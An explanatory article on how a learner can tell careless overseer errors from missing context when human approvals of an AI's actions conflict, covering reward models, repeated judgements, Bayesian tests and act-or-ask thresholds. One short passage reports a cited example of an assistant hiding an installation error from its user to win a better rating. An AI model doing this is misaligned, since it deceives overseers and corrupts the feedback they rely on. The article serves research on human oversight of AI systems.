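# Telling Rater Noise from Missing Context When Human Approvals of an AI's Actions Conflict

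## Why an overseer's approvals can conflict

Many AI systems learn what they may do from a person who approves some of their actions and refuses others. Sometimes these answers conflict, as when the person approves an action on Monday but refuses it on Tuesday in circumstances that look the same to the system. The refusal may be a mistake, or the person may have noticed something that the system does not represent.

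*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that delivers packages on a university campus and needs permission to open doors. At first, the robot's software records only that a door is closed. For closed doors, it has collected, say, half approvals and half refusals, so the person's answers look random. When the software also records the size of each door, it finds that the person approved every light door and refused every heavy one.

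The example is only an illustration, and it depends on Basich and colleagues' assumption that the person is "ε-consistent", meaning that the person gives the same answer to the same question with probability at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. (In their simulations, the person has a 5% chance of answering at random.) Someone that reliable would almost never produce an even split by accident, so the split points to a missing fact, and they built an algorithm to search for it. The same split would be much weaker evidence of a missing fact if the person were less reliable.

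The *overseer* is the person (simulated, in many experiments) who approves, refuses, overrides or rates an AI's actions. The *learner* is the AI trained on this feedback. A *situation* is everything about the world when the overseer responded, including the weight of the door and whatever else the learner cannot represent. A *state* is the learner's description of a situation, which for the robot is just "closed door".

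Several situations can share one state, often without harm. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) gives the example of the children's game of hot and cold, played on an infinite grid. A player who hears only "warm" or "cold" can reach the goal in nearly the shortest time by keeping track of eight directions of movement. The player's position on the grid never matters, because the same move is right in many positions.

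An overseer's approvals can conflict when situations that look identical to the learner call for different actions. *Lateralization in Agents' Decision Making* (2023) describes this problem, called *perceptual aliasing*, as a long-standing obstacle for robots that learn to navigate, since the inconsistent rewards keep them from settling on a stable policy. Sometimes the learner does settle on a policy, but not the best one. *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (2019) retells a small maze example by McCallum in which the learner can tell only whether it faces north or south, so two different places both look like "facing north". When the learner averages its returns over the two places, it learns to turn right whichever way it faces.

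A *missing feature* is a fact that the overseer's judgement depends on but the learner's state doesn't include, such as the size of the door. *State splitting* fixes this by replacing one state with two or more, which the learner tells apart by an added feature or by what happened earlier.

### How feedback trains a learner

The delivery robot learns from approvals and overrides. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) had earlier set out the design, in which the kind of feedback depends on how much freedom the robot has at that moment. If the robot must ask first, the overseer approves or disapproves. If it may act while somebody watches, the overseer takes over or does nothing. The robot estimates how likely each response is for each state and action, then picks the level of autonomy with the lowest expected cost, which includes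 the human's time. Conflicting responses leave its estimate near the middle, so it can't confidently predict what the overseer will do.

Chatbots mostly learn from comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual sequence. People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these human judgements to train a *reward model*, which scores an AI's outputs or actions. They then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

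The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two replies, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so we can invert it to calculate that difference from how often raters prefer A. If they prefer A 99% of the time, the difference is about 4.6. At 80% it is about 1.4, and at 50% it is zero. Conflict between raters therefore reduces the inferred difference in reward, whatever caused the conflict.

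Suppose raters choose "open the door" over "wait for help" in 80 comparisons out of 100. The Bradley-Terry model fits a difference of 1.4 between the two actions' scores, whether the raters chose to wait in the other 20 because those doors were heavy, or all the doors were light and the raters made 20 mistakes. The model has no term that distinguishes these cases. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, note that it is the common way to allow for people being noisy or inconsistent. A learner that uses it therefore in effect treats the conflict as noise.

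In practice, even the smaller difference can disappear. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of replies. The models scored the replies in disputed pairs about as far apart as those in pairs the raters agreed on. This could be partly because developers usually keep only the majority's choice, which removes the conflict before training, but the pattern persisted when Zhang and colleagues trained on every rater's label.

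### Five causes of conflict

*Label noise* is feedback that differs from what the same overseer would say after carefully judging the same situation. The *noise rate* is the probability that a piece of feedback is label noise. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise more loosely, as any unwanted variation that obscures the true label. That definition works where a true label exists independently of the rater, but it is less helpful where the learner has to learn the overseer's own judgement.

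*Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement by whether they come from the data, the task or the annotator, and separates systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation. For approvals, it is more useful to distinguish five causes based on what the overseer knew, what the learner knew, and whether the overseer had a settled opinion.

The simplest reason for a conflict is that an overseer made a careless mistake. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for *repeats* in a public dataset of chatbot ratings. A repeat is a second judgement of exactly the same situation, by the same overseer or another. In one repeat, the chatbot had merely copied the user's prompt back, and the same rater gave this reply 47 points out of 100 one time and 1 the other. The 1 is clearly right, and the rater seems not to have read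 the reply when giving it 47.

Mistaken approvals can be common when an AI asks for permission all day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of mistakes. The company also had a research vendor test 1,053 paid testers, who saw one clearly dangerous command per session. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which is a reason to read these results with some caution. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so programmers with something to lose may do better.

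Still, nearly all of these errors are mistaken approvals, so if a learner takes a majority vote, many careless approvals will outvote one careful refusal. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about such prompts and surveyed 115 more. About a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approve by default. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences.

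An overseer can also have an unstable opinion, or none. One rater in Ghafouri and colleagues' data scored an exchange in which a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. The rater gave it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It is hard to say which score was wrong, because careful judgement of a greeting doesn't favour any particular score. In a different case, a rater gave a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 points once and 54 another time. The answer can be read as balanced or evasive, and Ghafouri and colleagues think the score depended on which reading struck the rater at the time. We can learn something from these two scores about what the rater cares about, but not a fixed score for the answer.

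Approvals can also conflict because raters differ in their values or in how they read the criterion. When asked which reply is more helpful, one person may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for something to act on, and each may be consistent. Zhang and colleagues concluded that over 75% of the disagreements in their two datasets had to do with matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. In one example, somebody asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and a rater could choose either the 356-word reply or the 53-word reply without making a mistake.

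A reward model trained on everyone's pooled, anonymous choices lacks the rater's identity, just as the robot lacks the door size. Siththaranjan and colleagues call both *hidden context*, which is anything that affects preference judgements but is not an input to the reward model. Their mathematics can also treat random error as hidden context, by representing it as an unseen number that changes with every judgement. This is convenient for proofs, but it means that detecting hidden context does not establish that there is a feature worth adding.

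The fourth cause, as in the door example, is a fact that the overseer saw and the learner did not. Basich and colleagues give a second case from the same campus. The robot judges a pedestrian crossing by the number of vehicles nearby, while its overseer may also consider visibility, the time of day and the weather. If the overseer refuses an empty crossing because of a blind corner, the refusal looks arbitrary to the robot. The same can easily happen with coding agents. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners accept or refuse the same permission depending on its scope, the task and the environment, and 31% of those surveyed said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. An agent that records only the command would treat some of these differences as inconsistency.

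The fifth cause reverses the roles, so that the learner has a fact the overseer lacks. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, use the example of an AI assistant that installs software. The installation fails, and the assistant redirects the error message so that the user never sees it. The user then prefers this session to one that shows the error.

An overseer who does see the evidence may well answer differently. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe an agent that asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but several steps earlier the agent had filled the file with raw invoice rows that the user had said not to send out. Their experiment mixed such cases with simpler violations that are evident from the requested action and its details alone. Participants who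 saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of all the unsafe requests, while those who also saw the action's exact details, the user's original restriction and a full log approved 32.5%. Each group had only 20 volunteers, so these figures are imprecise. Evidence can be missing even for a single command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that ordinary permission prompts show commands but not what they will do to the user's files, so approving a routine-looking script authorizes whatever code is inside it.

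An approval is label noise if the prompt left out evidence that would have led the overseer to refuse after a careful look at the whole situation. This error recurs whenever the same evidence is left out, so collecting more approvals through the same prompt does not average it away. The learner already has the fact that matters, so a missing feature does not explain the error. The fix is to change the information shown to the overseer.

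### What each mistake costs

A learner facing a conflict can go wrong by calling a missing feature noise, or by calling noise a missing feature.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 closed doors are light. If the robot treats the refusals as noise, it will open every closed door. It will be right four times out of five, but wrong at every heavy door. More feedback will not help, because the next thousand answers will contain the same mixture of approvals and refusals.

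Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine the same mistake in a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money, and the average satisfaction score could well rise.

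When approvals and rejections are split almost evenly, the more likely result is wasted human effort. Basich and colleagues discuss a robot that can push doors open but cannot pull them. Because it cannot tell the two types apart, correct and consistent feedback looks random to it. Their system still converges, but possibly at low competence, in which case people keep supervising or opening doors that the robot could have opened alone.

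The opposite mistake is to treat an overseer's slip as evidence of a real distinction. Suppose the robot has asked about six light doors, and the overseer approved five and refused one by mistake. The software has also recorded a hundred irrelevant yes-or-no facts about each door, such as whether it is blue, each as likely to be true as false. Any one of these facts has a 1 in 32 chance of perfectly separating the refusal from the approvals, and the chance that at least one of the hundred does so is about 96%. The robot could then learn a worthless rule, such as one about blue doors. With ten doors instead of six, the chance falls to about 18%, which is still risky.

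False features also leave less data for each state. Five yes-or-no features turn one state into 32. If the robot had a thousand answers for the single state, an even split leaves about 31 for each new one. With a true approval rate of 80%, the standard error of its estimate rises from a little over one percentage point to about seven.

Mustakim and Lehnert combine these two problems in a single bound on how much performance a learner loses. The bound includes approximation error, which comes from merging things that should be kept apart, and estimation error, which comes from having too little experience of each state. Their theory is about learners that move from small tasks to larger ones, but the same division applies to an overseer's approvals. More data of the same kind reduces the estimation error but not the approximation error. A wrongly merged state therefore remains a problem as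 data accumulates, while a wrongly split one is the bigger danger early on, when the robot has asked about only a few doors.

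## What conflicting approvals can and cannot prove

Suppose the delivery robot has asked about a thousand closed doors, once each, and the overseer approved 700. The overseer may be erratic, approving any door with probability 0.7 even though the doors are all alike. Or 70% of the doors may be light and always get approval, while the other 30% are heavy and never do. If the robot records only "closed door", any given sequence of answers is equally likely under both explanations, so no analysis of the sequence can favour one over the other.

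Many explanations in between fit just as well. If the overseer gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, a 70% approval rate means that 75% of the doors are acceptable. With 20% errors, it means 83% are acceptable, and with 30% errors, all of them are. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) gives an example with three possible answers, in which two different sets of error rates and correct answers produce exactly the same mix of labels. The paper concludes that one noisy label per item is not enough to recover the correct labels without further assumptions.

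A learner might try to find only which answer is more likely to be right in each state. Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, proved that even this is usually impossible when the learner doesn't know the error rates. Their proof assumes that errors depend only on the correct answer and not on the item, which ought to make the problem easier. The one exception is a choice between two answers that are correct equally often, but a learner can't verify from noisy labels that this condition holds. Requests for approval are unlikely to meet it, since most of what a working AI asks to do is probably fine.

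The problem is worst when errors all go in one direction. Suppose the overseer approves 60% of requests in some state. If the overseer makes no mistakes, 60% of the requests are acceptable. But if a tired overseer approves every acceptable request and 40% of the unacceptable ones, only a third are acceptable. Anthropic's figures for coding agents leave a similarly wide range. Its users refuse 3% of prompts. If they caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as its paid testers did, and refused nothing else, 22% of the commands would be dangerous. That is almost certainly far too high, because people also refuse harmless commands they don't want, but we can't rule it out from the 3% alone.

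### What a second judgement adds

The robot can separate the two explanations by asking about each door twice. If the second answer doesn't depend on the first, an erratic overseer gives matching answers with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If the cause is heavy doors, the answers always match. An erratic overseer would give ten matching pairs out of ten only 0.4% of the time, so asking twice about ten doors gives fairly strong evidence.

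Asking again only about the refusals takes even fewer questions. An erratic overseer refuses the same door again 30% of the time, so if asked again about three refused doors, they would refuse all three only 2.7% of the time. Getting evidence that strong from randomly chosen pairs takes about seven pairs.

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, make the same argument about a model that reads X-rays and gives a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. The scans may be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, but the model can't tell which. With one doctor's opinion per scan, the two cases look the same. With two independent opinions per scan, the doctors disagree half the time if the scans are ambiguous and never if they are clear.

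The general form is a standard identity. Let p be the probability that the overseer approves a particular situation. It can differ between situations that share a state, and its average over them is p̄. Then

p̄(1 − p̄) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The left side is the total variance of a single answer, and it is all we can estimate from one answer per situation. The term E[p(1 − p)] is the average variance among answers to the same situation, and Var(p) is the variance of the approval rate across situations. The total is 0.21 in both examples, but it comes entirely from the first term for the erratic overseer and entirely from the second for heavy doors.

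Two answers to one situation disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the disagreement rate estimates the scatter. Subtracting the scatter from the total variance gives Var(p). Ahdritz and colleagues proved that two answers per situation are enough for this, whatever the distribution of p. For example, if the overseer in the heavy-door case also slips 5% of the time, the approval rate is 68% and pairs disagree 9.5% of the time. The scatter is then about 0.05 out of a total of 0.22, and differences between doors account for the other 78% of the variance. The estimates are less precise with small samples. With a hundred pairs and a true disagreement rate of 42%, the margin of error on the scatter is about 0.05 either way.

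Pairs of judgements on the same door show how much the approval rate varies between doors, but not how it is distributed. Suppose 70% of judgements are approvals and 24% of pairs disagree. The overseer might always approve half the doors and approve the other half 40% of the time. But the same figures arise if the overseer approves 80% of the doors 85% of the time and the other 20% only 10% of the time. The difference matters because only the second case includes doors that the overseer nearly always refuses. A third judgement of each door would help, because exactly one refusal in three turns up for 14% of doors in the first case and 27% in the second. More generally, if p is the approval rate for a single source, *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) shows that t answers per source are enough to estimate the averages of p, p² and so on up to the t-th power.

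Nguyen and colleagues reach the same number with a different method. They model each label as a noisy report of a hidden correct answer and show that determining the error rates requires at least 2C − 1 labels per item, where C is the number of possible answers. With two possible answers, approve or refuse, each item needs at least three labels.

Since extra labels are expensive, they propose borrowing them from similar items, on the hypothesis that similar items get similar labels. This does well on standard image benchmarks, but it would fail badly here because the doors that look most similar to the robot include both light and heavy ones. Borrowed pairs would match only 58% of the time, and the robot would conclude that the overseer is erratic. The method assumes that items which look alike to the learner are alike, and conflicting approvals call that assumption into question.

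### Training a model on pairs

The robot so far has had a fixed list of states, but a neural network has no such list, and its developers can't easily tell which inputs it fails to distinguish. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to have the network estimate Var(p) itself. The network is trained to predict two independent answers to the same input, and it is given the first answer before it predicts the second. If it already has the right probability for each answer, the first one doesn't improve its prediction of the second. If it is lumping together inputs with different probabilities, the first answer helps indicate which of those inputs it has been given, and its prediction of the second shifts. The paper compares this to a student peeking at somebody else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't know the material.

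The size of the shift gives the estimate. With an approval rate of 70%, it is

Var(p) = 0.7 × (P(second approval, given a first approval) − 0.7)

For heavy doors, a first approval guarantees a second, so this comes to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For the erratic overseer, a first approval doesn't change the probability of a second, so the result is zero.

Johnson and colleagues proved that the estimate is correct, on average over the inputs that the network treats alike, as long as its predictions of pairs are calibrated. (A calibrated prediction of 30% comes true 30% of the time.) For example, when the estimated variance is at most 0.0005, at least 95% of situations have an approval rate within 0.1 of the network's prediction. The proof assumes nothing about how people's answers depend on the input. Earlier work had shown that a learner with only one label per input can't give such a guarantee without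 assumptions of this kind.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small photographs that more than 50 people each had labelled, where the network had to predict what share of people would choose each label. The best version trained on pairs predicted an average squared error of 0.054, and the true figure was 0.052. A common alternative is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as a sign of ignorance. Eight such networks predicted an error of 0.014 when the true figure was 0.053. When the researchers scrambled part of each picture and added more classes, the eight networks still predicted 0.014, although their true error had risen to 0.148. The pair-trained network predicted 0.153, and its true error was 0.150. Networks that miss the same feature can agree, so their agreement is poor evidence that no feature is missing.

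Ahdritz and colleagues used the same photographs, but adjusted an already trained network instead of training a new one on pairs. They grouped images for which the network made similar predictions, then recorded how people's labels varied within each group. Their estimates of this variation improved with more labels per image, and using more than two clearly helped. The images where they blamed the network were mostly odd angles and close crops that people recognise easily. Most of the images where they blamed the labels were blurry, but one, of a cat in somebody's arms, looks clear and still divided the labellers. A developer guessing which images were ambiguous would probably have missed it.

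This is good evidence that the method works, but there is a complication for approvals. Each photograph's labels came from different people, so lasting differences of opinion between them count as scatter, and not all of that scatter is label noise.

### When repeats mislead

Memory makes an overseer look too consistent. Suppose the erratic overseer repeats a remembered answer half of the time. Pairs of answers then match 79% of the time instead of 58%, and half of the noise looks like a difference between doors. Researchers try to prevent this by disguising the repeat. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters saw the same pair of chatbot replies again after a substantial delay and in reverse order. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), annotators marked the uses of a rhetorical device that annoyed them, and 40 early items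 in each batch reappeared later under new identifiers, mixed in with the rest.

A long delay causes its own problem, because the overseer's standards may change in the meantime. One of those annotators reported that labelling had made them better at noticing some uses. An otherwise perfectly consistent overseer who decides between two rounds to allow heavy doors will produce a mismatched pair for every heavy door, and these mismatches will look like noise.

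The whole situation also has to stay the same when the request is repeated, not just the robot's record of it. If the overseer refused a crossing because of rain and the robot asks again on a dry day, the overseer approves and the robot mistakes the effect of the weather for rater noise. Replaying a recorded request has a similar problem if the original decision depended on something outside the recording. Some situations can't recur at all. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of health outcomes, which happen only once per patient.

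When every rater makes the same error, such as approving a command because the prompt hides the danger, their ratings agree, so repeats don't reveal the error. Shared errors can also look like a missing feature. If people tend to approve anything with "routine" in its description, approval rates will differ between commands, and a learner that adds the description to its state will predict approvals better but also learn the raters' error.

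Finally, approvals may conflict because raters consistently differ from one another. Suppose 70% of raters always approve a certain action and the other 30% always refuse it. Two randomly chosen raters will disagree 42% of the time, as often as two answers from an erratic overseer, but no rater will ever contradict themselves. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that the gap between the rate at which different raters disagree and the rate at which individual raters contradict themselves measures the persistent disagreement between raters. This is the same identity as before, with raters in place of situations.

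A learner with enough data can therefore split the variance into noise, differences between raters, and differences between doors. Suppose two answers differ 10% of the time when the same rater judges the same door twice, 24% of the time when different raters judge the same door, and 42% of the time when different raters judge different doors. Noise then accounts for half the first rate, or 0.05. Differences between raters account for half the increase from 10% to 24%, or 0.07, and differences between doors account for half the increase from 24% to 42%, or 0.09. The total variance is 0.21.

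This only works if some raters judge the same door twice. Specialists in educational testing have long faced the same limit when they divide up the variance of exam scores. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, uses 14,400 scores, one for each combination of 300 people, two tasks, six text encoders and four scoring methods. With only one score per combination, an effect peculiar to one combination can't be separated from random error. Similarly, if every overseer judged every door only once, one overseer's principled objection to one door would look just like a slip.

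Without repeated judgments from the same rater, a learner can use information about the raters instead. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses raters' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic disagreement between groups. On synthetic data with known correct labels, the model recovered those labels better than traditional methods of combining answers. However, background information can only help with disagreements that follow the recorded groups. If two people with the same background disagree because they hold different values, the model has little basis for distinguishing their disagreement from noise.

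### Tests without repeats

A learner whose log contains no repeats can still test whether there are more refusals than the overseer's slips would explain, but the result depends on the noise rate it assumes. Suppose a state has 30 answers, the minimum Basich and colleagues require before their robot looks for a missing feature. If every door is acceptable and the overseer slips 5% of the time, the probability of six or more refusals is about 0.003, so six refusals are strong evidence of a missing feature. At a noise rate of 10%, the probability is 0.07 and the evidence is weak. At 20%, it is 0.57 and six refusals are no evidence of a missing feature.

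The learner can't determine the noise rate from the 30 answers alone, so it has to use other evidence, such as repeats in another state. This assumes the overseer is equally careful in both places. Anthropic's testers became much less careful as a session went on, so the assumption can fail even within one session.

### Testing a recorded feature

The learner is in a much better position if it has recorded the feature but hasn't been using it. The limit on single judgements applies only to situations that look identical, so it doesn't apply to two doors with different recorded weights.

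Suppose the overseer approved 15 of 30 doors, and 15 of the 30 have some recorded feature. The learner can compare the hypothesis that all 30 doors share one approval rate with the hypothesis that doors with and without the feature have separate rates. If it regards every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand, the probability of a particular sequence with *a* approvals and *r* refusals is *a*! *r*! / (*a* + *r* + 1)!.

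For a single rate, this gives 15! × 15! / 31!, or about 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the overseer approved 14 of the 15 doors with the feature and 1 of the 15 without it, each group has probability 14! × 1! / 16! = 1/240. Multiplying the two gives about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. The ratio of the probabilities under the two hypotheses, called the *Bayes factor*, is about 83,000 to 1 in favour of splitting the state.

If the numbers are instead 9 of 15 and 6 of 15, the Bayes factor is 0.75, slightly against splitting. Two separate rates always fit the data at least as well as one, but the split hypothesis also spreads its probability over many outcomes that didn't happen. A small difference between the groups isn't enough to overcome this built-in penalty for extra complexity.

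The Bayes factor for one feature is misleading if the learner has tried a hundred features. The table shows how often at least one of a hundred irrelevant features would split the answers as unevenly as this, in either direction. It assumes the features are independent and each is true of 15 doors.

| Approvals with and without the feature | Bayes factor for splitting | Chance that one of 100 irrelevant features does as well |
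|---|---|---|
| 14 and 1 | 83,000 | 0.03% |
| 13 and 2 | 1,700 | 1.4% |
| 12 and 3 | 91 | 25% |
| 11 and 4 | 10 | 93% |
| 9 and 6 | 0.75 | almost 100% |

A split of 11 and 4 would be reasonable evidence if the learner had thought of the feature in advance, but it is worthless if it is the best result among a hundred features. One correction is to divide the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of features. A single feature then needs a result that chance would produce less than 0.05% of the time, which 13 and 2 meets but 12 and 3 does not.

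A Bayesian learner makes this correction through its prior. If it gives even odds that one of the hundred features matters, each feature starts at odds of 1 to 100 compared with no split. Multiplying by the Bayes factor gives odds of about 835 to 1 in favor with the 14 and 1 split, roughly even odds with 12 and 3, and 10 to 1 against with 11 and 4. Combinations of features are also possible explanations, and a hundred features make 4,950 pairs.

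The learner can also use some of its data to choose the best feature and the rest to test it. Basich and colleagues hold back a quarter of the feedback for this purpose. Because the learner tests only one feature on the held-back data, the result needs no correction for the other features it considered. If approvals and refusals are equally common, a useless rule has a 1 in 256 chance of predicting eight out of eight new answers correctly.

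A feature that passes predicts the overseer's answers, but it may not be the reason for them. If all the heavy doors on campus are blue, colour will pass as easily as weight, and the robot can't learn which one matters until it encounters a heavy door of another colour.

### When nobody recorded the feature

Even if no recorded feature passes, the refusals could have a cause that the robot never recorded. Basich and colleagues proved that their robot eventually learns to predict the overseer's answers, but the proof assumes that the robot has access to everything the overseer considers. The proof doesn't apply if the overseer considers weight and the robot can't sense it.

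Repeated answers about the same situation can still show that something is missing. If pairs of these answers match far more often than the overall approval rate predicts, the approval rate differs between situations. Some fact must explain the difference, though it could be a bias the raters share. The learner then has evidence of a missing feature but can't use it to separate the situations, because it can't tell which group a new door belongs to.

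Suspicion alone can be useful, as Johnson and colleagues found in a simulated world called Frozen Lake. A shortcut to the goal crosses the ice, but the unsafe part of the lake changes each time. The experts always know where it is and avoid it, while the learner can see it only half the time. Ordinary imitation would teach the learner to cross at random when it can't see the danger.

Johnson and colleagues instead trained the learner on pairs of expert routes with the same unsafe patch. When the patch was hidden, seeing one expert's route across the ice made a similar second route much more likely, so the choice of route depended on something the learner couldn't see. They then had the learner reject any route with this property, and it walked around the lake without ever having seen an expert make a mistake or learning where the patch was.

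Later outcomes can sometimes take the place of repeats. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) looks at physicians' decisions to hospitalise patients. The test swaps the decisions for two patients with identical recorded features and checks whether the decisions then fit the outcomes better or worse. If the physicians knew nothing beyond the record, swaps should help about as often as they hurt. Among 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps made the fit worse and only 2 made it better, a split that would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. The physicians must have been using information outside the recorded features, although the test doesn't identify it.

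Applying this test to approvals requires an outcome even when the overseer refused. That may be possible for a physician's patients, who get better or worse whatever the physician decides. It is harder for the robot, because when it isn't allowed to open a door, no one observes what would have happened if it had.

### How sure a learner must be before it acts

A learner often has to choose between acting and asking before it knows whether conflicting approvals come from rater noise or missing context. Suppose it gains 1 point if an action is acceptable and loses 20 if it is not. Asking the overseer takes 0.5 off its score and always gets the right answer, and the learner then goes ahead only if the action is acceptable. Every case is acceptable if the past refusals were noise, but 20% are unacceptable if a feature is missing.

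Let u be the learner's overall probability that the action is unacceptable. Acting without asking is worth (1 − u) − 20u on average, and asking is worth (1 − u) − 0.5. Both include the same gain from acceptable actions, so acting is better only if 20u is less than 0.5, which means u is below 2.5%. Since u is 20% of the probability that a feature is missing, that probability has to be below 12.5%. The learner should therefore act without asking only if it assigns a probability above 87.5% to the refusals being noise.

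Suppose again that the overseer refuses six times in 30, and that the learner starts out undecided between noise alone and a missing feature that makes 20% of doors unacceptable. If the learner knows that the overseer slips 5% of the time, it should end up about 98% sure that a feature is missing. If the noise rate is 20%, noise alone would produce six refusals on average. But a missing feature would produce six refusals fairly often too, so the learner should be only about 75% sure of noise and should still ask the overseer.

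In general, the learner has to be more than 1 − c/(L × f) sure of noise, where c is the cost of asking, L is the loss from an unacceptable action and f is the share of cases that a missing feature would make unacceptable. Changing one number at a time from the example:

- With a loss of 100 instead of 20, the threshold rises to 97.5%. With a loss of 5, it falls to 50%.
- If asking costs only 0.1, the threshold is again 97.5%.
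- If a missing feature would make half of all cases unacceptable, it is 95%. If it would affect only 5% of cases, it is 50%.

When the penalty for asking is larger than what the action could gain, the learner should choose between acting and leaving the door alone. With the original loss of 20, it should act only if it is more than about 76% sure that the conflict is noise.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that asking always gets the right answer. Suppose the overseer approves all acceptable actions and 86% of unacceptable ones, the rate at which Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands. Asking then prevents very little harm and still carries the 0.5 penalty. With these numbers, asking is never the best choice, and the learner again acts above 76% and does nothing below it. Asking will help only once such a careless overseer has better information or fewer questions to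 answer.

The calculation also leaves out the value of what the learner could find out by asking. In Basich and colleagues' original design, nobody watches a robot once it reaches the highest level of autonomy, so it gets no more feedback. If it has mistaken the refusals for noise, it will keep opening heavy doors uncorrected. A learner that expects to meet the same state many times therefore has a reason to ask somewhat more often than the threshold implies.

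## Learning algorithms that split states, tested in simulation

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. If its state represents two different situations as the same, an action can earn different rewards on different occasions, and the program has to work out whether chance or a missing feature is responsible. Researchers have tested ways to do this in mazes and other simulations since the early 1990s.

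*Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991) introduced the term "perceptual aliasing". Its simulated robot stacks coloured blocks and can attend to only two objects at a time. The robot's state leaves out most of the rest of the scene, so different arrangements of blocks can produce the same state.

They showed the damage with a row of eight squares, numbered here from 0 to 7. Reaching square 7 earns 5,000 points, and each step after the first takes 20% off the reward's remaining value. The *return* from a square is the total reward the learner collects from there on, reduced in this way. It is 4,000 from square 5, two steps from the goal, and 2,048 from square 2, five steps away.

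Merging two squares can keep the policy from settling even when the same action is right on both. Suppose squares 2 and 5 look identical and the learner should move right on each. (Whitehead and Ballard call any such overlap "perceptual aliasing", even if the same action is right in both places.) The learner estimates the value of each square from the value of the next one. From square 3 it can step left to square 2 or right to square 4. Square 4 leads to square 5, which looks the same as square 2, so the learner values square 4 at 80% of its estimate for the merged square. Stepping left therefore looks better, although it leads away from the goal. Once the learner keeps turning back, it rarely reaches square 5, so the merged square's value falls until moving right looks better again, and the cycle repeats.

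An overseer who judged each move separately would approve moving right on both squares, so a learner that only had to predict those approvals could safely merge the squares. Predicting returns can require finer distinctions, because they depend on everything that happens afterwards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Selective Perception and Hidden State*, McCallum uses another maze to make the same point, that the distinctions needed to represent the best policy are not always enough to learn it.

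Whitehead and Ballard's remedy, the Lion algorithm, avoids merged states instead of splitting them. After each move, the robot shifts its attention four times to get several views of the same blocks, and it relies on the view with the highest estimated value. If that estimate turns out one step later to be too high, the algorithm resets it to zero. A merged view averages good and bad situations, so its estimate will eventually be too high, and the robot will stop relying on it after the reset.

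This only works in a world without chance, because the algorithm suppresses a state at the slightest variation in its returns. Applied to approvals, it would suppress a state after one careless refusal. Whitehead and Ballard had first tried a milder rule, which subtracts the variance of the returns from their average, but it performed poorly on their block-stacking task. One reason was that the robot didn't meet the merged situations equally often, so even a badly merged state could show little variance. The same would happen with the doors if only 2% of them were heavy. The variance of a consistent overseer's answers would be about 0.02, a tenth of what it was when 30% were heavy, but the AI could still get every heavy door wrong.

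### Splitting on a recorded feature

Chapman and Kaelbling (1991), in *Input Generalization in Delayed Reinforcement Learning*, took the more direct approach of splitting the state. Their G algorithm, described in the section *Decision Trees* of Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey of reinforcement learning, starts by treating the whole environment as a single state, then collects statistics on every yes-or-no feature in the input. If the estimated values of actions differ significantly depending on whether some feature is true, the algorithm splits the state on that feature and repeats the process within each half.

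In one of Chapman and Kaelbling's test domains, G reliably found the best policy. They also ran neural networks with many combinations of settings, and none of the networks found it.

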